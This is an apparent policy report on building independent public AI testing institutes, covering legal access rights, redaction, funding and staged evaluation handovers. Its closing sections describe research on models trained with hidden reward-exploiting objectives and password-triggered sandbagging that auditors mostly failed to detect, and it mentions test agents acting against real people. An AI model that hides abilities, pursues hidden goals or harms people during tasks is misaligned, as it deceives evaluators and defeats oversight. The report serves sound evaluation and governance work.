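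The obstacle was the American government, so a better agreement between AISI and Anthropic would probably not have prevented this. British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give Anthropic a reason to argue AISI's case in Washington. Such a law would have had no effect at first in this case, because Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to American organisations. For a public institute outside the United States, an agreement between governments may matter as much as one with the labs.

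### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest legal right of access. Its AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documents, including those on how it trained and tested a model, and any other information needed to check compliance.

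If the documents aren't enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The article doesn't mention weights, though its wording is probably broad enough to cover them. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

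California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to disclose information, but neither law gives officials a general right to test a model. The New York column is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the other columns are based on the laws themselves.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
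|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| What officials receive | Technical documents on request | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Reports of serious incidents |
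| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Right to test the model | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine would be €300 million. The same maximum also applies to a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

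The Commission's AI Office needs skilled people to use these powers, and it has few available. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. A count of those who can test a frontier model is hard to find, but it must be well below that total, and the office has many other duties. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal right to test models. The AI Office can hire outside experts, and METR lists technical assistance to the office among its partnerships. Using outside experts is a sensible way to start, though the office still needs enough experts of its own to judge their advice.

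The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's right to test is therefore clearest after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm. That right might not have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use the model.

California's law covers less but starts earlier. A lab must summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including ones it never releases. It must also report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. To protect trade secrets or security, a lab can redact what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what it removed. Illinois will add annual audits from 2028.

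These state laws may not survive in their present form. In June the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### METR inside Anthropic

None of these laws has yet produced anything as detailed as METR's November 2026 assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic allowed the assessment voluntarily. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

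*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which includes measures from the main stages of training, the computing power used for each, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

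METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

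The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

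METR had more evidence, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the best evidence. METR could not publish some key intermediate measures, its estimates of progress from better training methods, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore argue about the benchmarks, but they largely have to trust METR on the 80% figure and the absence of bottlenecks. That is uncomfortable because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it, so another expert who saw the same data might have disagreed with METR.

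Anthropic also cancelled one planned check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a regulator with a right to the data could have finished the check anyway.

### What the private report revealed

The assessment still revealed something that outsiders could not have found themselves. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was much less definite. Its central estimate was just under double, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a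 speed-up of 1.97 times.

Whether the figure was above two mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

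*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) went further, concluding from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company had already warned investors that it might soon meet it, so METR's report may not have changed its mind, but the report did let outsiders see how close the August figure had been.

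### The labs' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two main reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help people who want to do harm, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. In the case of METR's assessment, Anthropic said its concern was rivals.

The security concern is the easiest to accept, because detailed instructions for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers, and attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

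Concern about rivals is a harder reason for redaction to judge because it combines a private interest with a public one. If Anthropic has found a much better way to train models, publishing it would cost the company money and might also speed up a race that many people already think is too fast. But a lab could use the same argument to hide almost anything embarrassing about its progress, and only the lab and its evaluator can tell whether a particular redaction is justified.

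Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI evaluation is too young a field to rely on private judgement. A financial auditor can keep a client's books confidential because accountants mostly agree on how to read them. AI evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and they can't develop one if each team's evidence stays secret. METR's uncertainty about its redacted evidence supports this argument. Some secrets are still worth keeping, but by this argument the lab should have to justify each one.

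### Arrangements that let outsiders check

Labs and evaluators have begun to find ways around the problem. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, each of the four companies could redact its own non-public information but could not veto publication. METR sent them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy. Each company could also leave the project silently before approving any of its information for release, so one that disliked what METR was finding could have been left out of the report without explanation.

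METR acknowledged that this led it to push back only on the most important redactions and sometimes to leave out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its findings. Both choices are understandable because METR needs the companies to invite it back. A public institute with a legal right of access would have less reason to make them.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. They work in its offices and on its equipment, which should reduce the risk of a leak from METR's own systems. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can require METR to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally,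 but the six need its computers and passes to do their jobs, which comes fairly close to operational dependence. Anthropic could also end their access at any time.

METR's agreement for the November assessment allowed it to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. California's rule that a lab must justify its redactions and keep the originals would improve on this, if someone outside the lab can later read the originals.

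That reader could be a public institute. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might work once but is a poor way to check several labs every few months. It would be better for the law to let a few institute staff read every full assessment under a strict duty of confidentiality. They would publish whether they agreed with the evaluator and whether each redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. The lab could appeal to a judge or an independent panel, but shouldn't make the final decision.

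Redactions could also expire. A recipe for a biological weapon should stay secret indefinitely, but most information about training loses commercial value as rivals catch up. If Anthropic had to release METR's estimates of its training progress after 18 months, the estimates would probably be of little use to a competitor, and other researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

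## Funding and legal protection that outlast a change of government

Good access to models is of little use to an institute if politicians can underfund it, replace its director or stop it from publishing. All three have happened to CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department.

### CAISSI from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of NIST, and the leading labs agreed to share details of their models with it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, notes that the institute survived the change to the Trump administration, but with a new name and mission. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a shift from safety towards standards and innovation.

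A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended a long list of jobs for the centre, including testing Chinese models and bringing AI experts into government. But these were only recommendations, as the Washington think tank IFP points out, so the plan didn't oblige anyone to pay for them.

The change of government therefore did less harm than one might expect. The worst problems came in 2026, under the president whose plan had given the centre those jobs.

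In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director of CAISI. Burns was out after four days, and Chris Fall took the job instead. The department said it chose someone else while Burns was still in the process of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

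That month Lutnick also invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the centre. In May the department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes both events and adds that the centre had little influence on the June export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its staff seem to have tested the models days before they went offline, but the decision resulted from a dispute between the president's advisers.

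Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In the meantime the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director as well.

On 29 September, the White House unveiled an executive order that directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). By mid-October the centre had its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

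Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quoted two former officials who said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also found that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. By early December there was no public sign that either had changed.

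Some publishing continued despite the halt. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited that assessment in a letter to Lutnick, but complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Because the government releases only some results, people who rely on them can't tell what it has held back.

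### Whether closeness to the president helps

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. The White House stopped the centre from publishing test results before anyone proposed moving the centre's officials, though nobody has shown that it altered a result.

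However, being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. This is a fair point, because in June the people making the decision largely ignored the centre, even though it had some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

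British experience also supports the reply. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and Transformer judges that AISI has had more influence across its government than the American centre. Transformer also notes that the labs' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that the American centre found. This comparison may understate the American centre's work, because the centre can't publish and may have found weaknesses that nobody has listed.

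AISI kept publishing, while the American centre mostly stopped. Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to run the centre for about two months when its reports ended, and there is little sign yet that their involvement brought it money. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027 but, as IFP notes, it prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April. For now the critics have the stronger argument, though they probably most want a rule about publishing that applies regardless of whom the centre's officials report to.

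Members of both parties want the reports to be public again. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross in June that public findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which seems right because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers, though a summary of how well it did usually wouldn't.

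### How many evaluators $10 million buys

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer puts the centre's funding at just over a sixth. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brought the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The loan period ended in September, so the centre has a third less to spend unless Congress makes up the difference.

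IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and roughly $155,000 in other employment costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 evaluators for a year and leave almost nothing for computing.

No office could run like that. IFP's budget allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, adds 10% to the pay bill for other overheads, and then 18% of the total for contractors and computing. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of a testing unit, in which a quarter of the evaluators leave each year and recruits take nine months to train.

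| What the $10 million has to cover | Evaluators |
|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 28 |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing as well | 19 or 20 |
| The same, counting only those who have finished training | About 16 |

Those 16 people would share about $680,000 a year for computing, and tests are getting more expensive to run. Higher pay would shrink the team further. If the centre matched the $500,000 that a typical software engineer earns at an AI company, and its other costs per person stayed the same, the whole $10 million would pay for 15 evaluators, with nothing left over.

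IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Even the larger figure may be too low, because IFP assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need a major update. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had nearly stopped being informative by the time of Mythos 5. If the centre has to keep writing new tests, it can't move the large team that writes them to other work after the first set is finished.

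### Five ways to pay

The ratings below are judgements about how each source of money would suit a testing institute.

| Source | Size | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Small so far in the US | Weak: the legislature decides again each year | Strong from labs, weak from politicians |
| Multi-year settlement | Medium, judging by AISI | Fair: a new government can reopen it | Strong from labs, fair from politicians |
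| Compulsory levy on developers | Large if the law allows it | Strong if the law fixes the formula | Fair: labs can't withhold it, but somebody has to approve the budget |
| Voluntary money from labs | Large if they wish | Weak: a lab can stop paying | Weak from labs |
| Philanthropy | Small to medium | Fair until the grant ends | Strong from politicians, but a donor may own shares in a lab |

Goodwill has done little for the American centre's yearly budget. At a hearing in January 2026, Kratsios agreed that the centre would benefit from more resources, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). In June Obernolte proposed amending a bill about the centre to authorise $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains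 that a House procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million.

The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration had requested for 2027. Nearly everyone involved, including the committee's Republican chairman, wanted the centre to have more, but a procedural rule prevented it. Even the authorised amount isn't guaranteed, because Congress still has to vote for the actual funds each year.

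A multi-year settlement suits a testing institute better than a one-year one because evaluators take months to train and want permanent jobs. If the Treasury commits AISI's extra £120 million for several years, the money is useful partly for this reason. A multi-year settlement also reduces the risk of a year without hiring, like the one in the earlier example.

Philanthropy can pay for what governments are slow to fund. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to raise outside money for NIST, including for fellowships and partnerships at the centre. IFP sensibly wants public money to keep paying for the core work. However, the foundation could take money from industry, so the bill should bar gifts from any company whose models the centre tests. If donors pay for evaluators, the government could take over a rising share of the cost on a published schedule, as countries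 do under Gavi.

### The levy that pays for audit inspections

Voluntary funding worked poorly when American accountants tried it. Until 2002, the firms that audited listed companies reviewed each other's work under a supervisory board that the profession paid for. In 2000, the profession refused to pay for special reviews of whether the big firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. A month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review, which its rival Deloitte had carried out.

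After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory levy under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For 2026 the levy is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026).

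Evidence on whether the inspections improve audits is fairly encouraging. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that let the board's inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors became subject to inspection at different times. They found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's profit announcements once its auditor came under the board's oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

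Both studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality, since nobody can observe it directly. They also test the inspections, not the levy, so a board with the same powers and an ordinary government budget might have done as well.

In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the board. The House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC, the stock market regulator. The Senate's rules adviser found that this provision didn't qualify for the procedure that avoids a filibuster, and the Senate dropped it. A few weeks later the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the head of the board to resign, and she did.

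The SEC also approves the board's budget. For 2026, the budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the levy fell by 18.4%. The head's pay fell by 52% and that of the other four members by 42%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the board expected to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864.

King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes Atkins calling this oversight "a crucial check" on the board and saying that the levy works as a tax on public companies. His concern has some merit. A body that can bill companies has less reason to be careful with money, and the size of the pay cut implies that the board's head had been earning about $670,000. But the same oversight lets a hostile SEC shrink the board without asking Congress.

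Even so, the board kept nearly 95% of its staff through its worst year, and its budget is about 36 times CAISI's appropriation. A levy for AI testing could be tiny compared with the industry's spending. The $84 million IFP recommends is less than 0.03% of the $320 billion that four technology companies were expected to put into AI in 2025.

The PCAOB is an imperfect precedent for AI in one respect, because it inspects audit firms but gets most of its money from the thousands of companies those firms audit. An AI levy would fall on a handful of labs that the institute also tests, and each would pay enough to have reason to lobby hard over it. The law should therefore fix the levy formula, and labs should have no say over the budget, unlike in the FINRA-style plan from Demis Hassabis, where industry has close ties to the body it funds. A minister or regulator could still check for waste, but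 should have to give public reasons for a cut and should not be able to reduce the budget below a legal minimum.

### What the law can protect

A new institute would benefit from four kinds of legal protection, and CAISSI had at most part of one of them.

| Protection | Did CAISSI have it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A founding statute | No | The administration changed its name twice and its mission once without a vote in Congress |
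| A fixed term for the director | No | One director lasted four days and the next three months |
| A duty to publish | No: the AI Action Plan asked for some reports "as appropriate" | Most public reports stopped in June 2026 |
| Its own hiring rules | In part: NIST can pay some senior specialists above the normal cap | It still competes with labs that pay far more |

The bill that authorises $20 million a year would supply the first. Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee approved it a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill would write the centre into law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The committee added a duty to assess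 how far AI is automating AI research, but Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its job, according to the House Science Committee.

A founding statute protects an agency's existence much better than its ability to work. Congress created the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, by law in 2018. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that it still lost about 1,000 people, a third of its staff, to budget cuts under the present administration. A shutdown of its parent department then temporarily sent the remaining staff home. By May 2026 the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, less than a third of the number who had left. In June, Executive Order 14409 made CISA one of the agencies responsible for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, although it had lost many of the people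 who might have done that work.

Fixed terms look even weaker in the United States. Members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation serve six-year terms by law, but CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) cites one member as saying that the administration dismissed all 22 of them in April 2026. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term for the head of a testing centre might not survive a legal challenge. Fixed terms would still be worth having in countries where courts enforce them. AISI began without an act of Parliament, and a minister renamed it in 2025, so its present strength depends a good deal on ministers' support.

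Hiring rules matter more than they seem to, and the PCAOB is the best evidence. As a nonprofit corporation, it sets its own salaries. Even after a 52% pay cut, its head earns about $323,000, well above the 2026 limit of $253,100, including bonuses, for most federal employees. A testing centre with the same freedom could make competitive offers if it also had the money.

For the American centre, a duty to publish is probably the most valuable of the four because it applies to whoever is in charge. If a president replaced a director who wanted to publish, the new director would have the same duty. The law could require a public summary of every assessment within, say, 60 days of a model's release. If officials thought a result was too dangerous to publish, they would have to send it to the relevant committees of Congress and announce that they had done so. The president could still break such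 a law, but everyone could see that a report was missing.

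## Testing whether the recipient can work alone

An institute can have money, legal protection and a trained team and still do the work badly. Researchers in Kenya tested for this directly by having a charity and the government run the same programme at the same time.

### The same contract under two managers

Between June 2010 and October 2011, 128 government primary schools in Kenya could each hire an extra teacher on a short contract. The charity World Vision managed the programme in 64 of them, the education ministry managed it in the other 64, and a further 64 schools got no extra teacher. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) sorted similar schools into groups of three, then drew coloured balls from bags to decide which of these three arrangements each school got (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*).

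Pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and maths than those in the comparison schools. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. Pupils in the government's schools gained almost nothing on average.

| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in test scores (standard deviations) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Schools that hired a teacher at some point | 86% | 88% |
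| Teachers present when researchers visited | 73% | 63% |
| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

Both sides hired teachers and put them in the right classes about equally often, so an inspector who checked only whether each had followed the plan would have missed the problem. The two sides differed in daily management. The attendance gap could be chance, but the gaps in pay delays and monitoring probably weren't. Pupils tended to gain less where teachers were paid later, though that link was only marginally significant.

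Politics probably did more damage. In October 2010, before the trial had produced any results, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued and eventually went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government may well have expected permanent jobs however they taught. Among them, contact with the union was associated with test gains about 0.3 standard deviations smaller, but there was no such pattern among the charity's teachers. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half the gap in results between the government and the charity to this dispute.

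The headline result depends heavily on an adjustment for scores before the trial, which by chance were somewhat better in the government's schools. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 under the charity and 0.12 under the government, and the gap nearly disappears. The adjustment is reasonable, since earlier scores help to predict later ones. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a research network's summary of the trial, gives only the adjusted finding.

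One version of the programme did work under the government. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations where officials chose the teachers, paid them the higher of two salaries and trained school committees to oversee them. J-PAL suggests that a large bureaucracy needed central control to keep the programme consistent. That may be right, but only four schools tried this version. The ministry left out the committee training when it expanded the programme. The trial version most like the national one did badly, though it was also tested in only four government schools.

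The ministry's difficulties came from its own payroll, inspectors and labour relations, so training its officials at the charity's offices would not have revealed them. Similarly, a public AI institute that practises on a lab's machines, with the lab's engineers nearby, can show that its staff are skilled, but not whether it can get computing time approved within a week or whether its lawyers will let it publish. A fair test has to use the recipient's own systems, and an experienced team should do the same job at the same time for comparison.

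### From watching to working alone

A handover of AI oversight could proceed in four stages, ending with parallel running, in which an experienced team and the recipient do the same work separately and compare results. The experienced team could come from the lab or from an independent evaluator such as METR. The thresholds below are suggestions rather than tested standards.

| Stage | What the recipient does | What must be true before the next stage | What sends it back |
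|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Reads the logs of a live evaluation and writes down its conclusions before it sees the experienced team's | Its staff can explain odd scores without prompting | (It starts here) |
| Assisting | Runs parts of the evaluation, such as the sandbox or one set of tasks | At least two people can do each part, and repeat runs agree | Staff can't fix a fault in their part or say what caused it |
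| Leading with help | Plans, runs and reports a whole evaluation, and records every request for help | It has interpreted the results for an unfamiliar model without help | The experienced team has to correct an important finding |
| Working alone | Tests the same model as the experienced team, with no contact between them | On three models in a row the teams agree or can explain why they don't, and the recipient passes a blind test | It misses a serious weakness, can't explain a difference or loses control of a test |

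The third stage is the easiest to skip because the experienced team can always finish a job faster. The charities skipped it with water testing in Bolivia and Honduras. In the record of requests for help, a single request about whether to believe a score is more serious than forty about installing software.

Each team should send its findings to an outside referee, perhaps staff from another country's institute, before seeing the other's. Otherwise a nervous recipient will be tempted to move its figures towards the experts'. A disagreement shouldn't automatically count against the recipient. AISI found weaknesses in Fable 5's filters that a large public contest had not exposed, and a lab will sometimes have a commercial reason to prefer its own milder conclusion. When the lab has such a reason, METR would be a better comparison than the lab.

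An institute can be at different stages in different subjects. It might test hacking abilities on its own while its biologists are still assisting. After a failure, only the work concerned should normally go back, and only by one stage. If several trained people leave, the institute should repeat a parallel run even if nothing has gone wrong, because the team that passed no longer exists.

AISI has gone back a step before, though on its own initiative and not as part of a handover. After its agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its conditions for resuming were tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a fresh look at how it designed them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had met all three conditions by 1 October and could restart most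 of its evaluations. Most usefully, AISI stated the conditions when it announced the incident, so outsiders could check them later.

Parallel running is demanding because two teams need computing power and access to the same unreleased model. If a lab offers only ten days, there may not be time for both teams to complete every task. The experienced team could then repeat a quarter of the tasks, which the referee would choose after the recipient had finished.

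### What national institutes learned from testing together

Governments have already tried a small parallel run. In a pilot published in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On a set of school maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4%, while Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how much room the model had to reason and how the software picked out the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

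On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, but this time the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The Americans got the highest score after spending extra time on theirs. The first gap came from faults in the set-up and this one from a choice about elicitation, but nobody could have identified either cause from the scores alone. A referee comparing two teams therefore needs their logs as well as their results.

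The later exercises were larger but provide less evidence of independence, because the members divided the work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 on AI agents. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two open models, starting from shared settings. They then split the analysis with Canada, Kenya and South Korea. Sharing the work is a sensible way to do research, but it can't show whether any one of the six could have done the whole job.

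*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published record of three joint exercises to examine what each of the ten member institutes did. The institutes in charge always ran the models themselves, and Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. For the 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools they needed, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada's similar position suggests that national income doesn't fully explain which countries run the models. The documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a bigger role, or could have managed one.

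That division of labour had a drawback. AI judges scored the agents' behaviour in the same exercise and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the scoring tool wasn't theirs. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. By the stages above, this would move Kenya from assisting to leading with help.

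They found no joint exercise published since. The network has kept working on methods under a new name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guide to good practice that July. A shared guide should remove some accidental differences like those Singapore ran into. If the network runs another exercise, each institute could test one model from start to finish before any of them share findings.

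### Audits with planted flaws

Two teams can agree because both have missed the same flaw. Parallel running can't reveal this with a real model, because nobody knows the full list of its flaws. An examiner can instead train a model to have a particular flaw and ask the teams to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scores answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. The fourth failed. It could only send the model questions, without access to its weights or training data. An institute tested this way should therefore have the same access it will have in real work, or a good result may not carry over.

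*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea into a harder test. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. One group at AISI and its partners trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the group prove that the models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the group gave models misleading habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

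A second group of three or four auditors had to work out which models were sandbagging. A referee enforced the rules, and a practice round with easier models had tested the procedure. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to each of the others. They also had to support every accusation with evidence the referee could follow.

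After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model out of five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right, which is still below the two and a half that coin tosses would average. Retraining made both sandbagging models show their full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors couldn't rely on it to tell them apart.

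These auditors included specialists from one of the strongest public institutes in the world. A recipient that scored two out of five on the same test might be as good as anyone, so an experienced team has to take the test too. Results on the models without planted flaws matter just as much, because a team that flags every model will never miss a planted flaw. In the first round, the auditors wrongly flagged all three of these models. An examiner therefore has to report false alarms as well as the flaws found.

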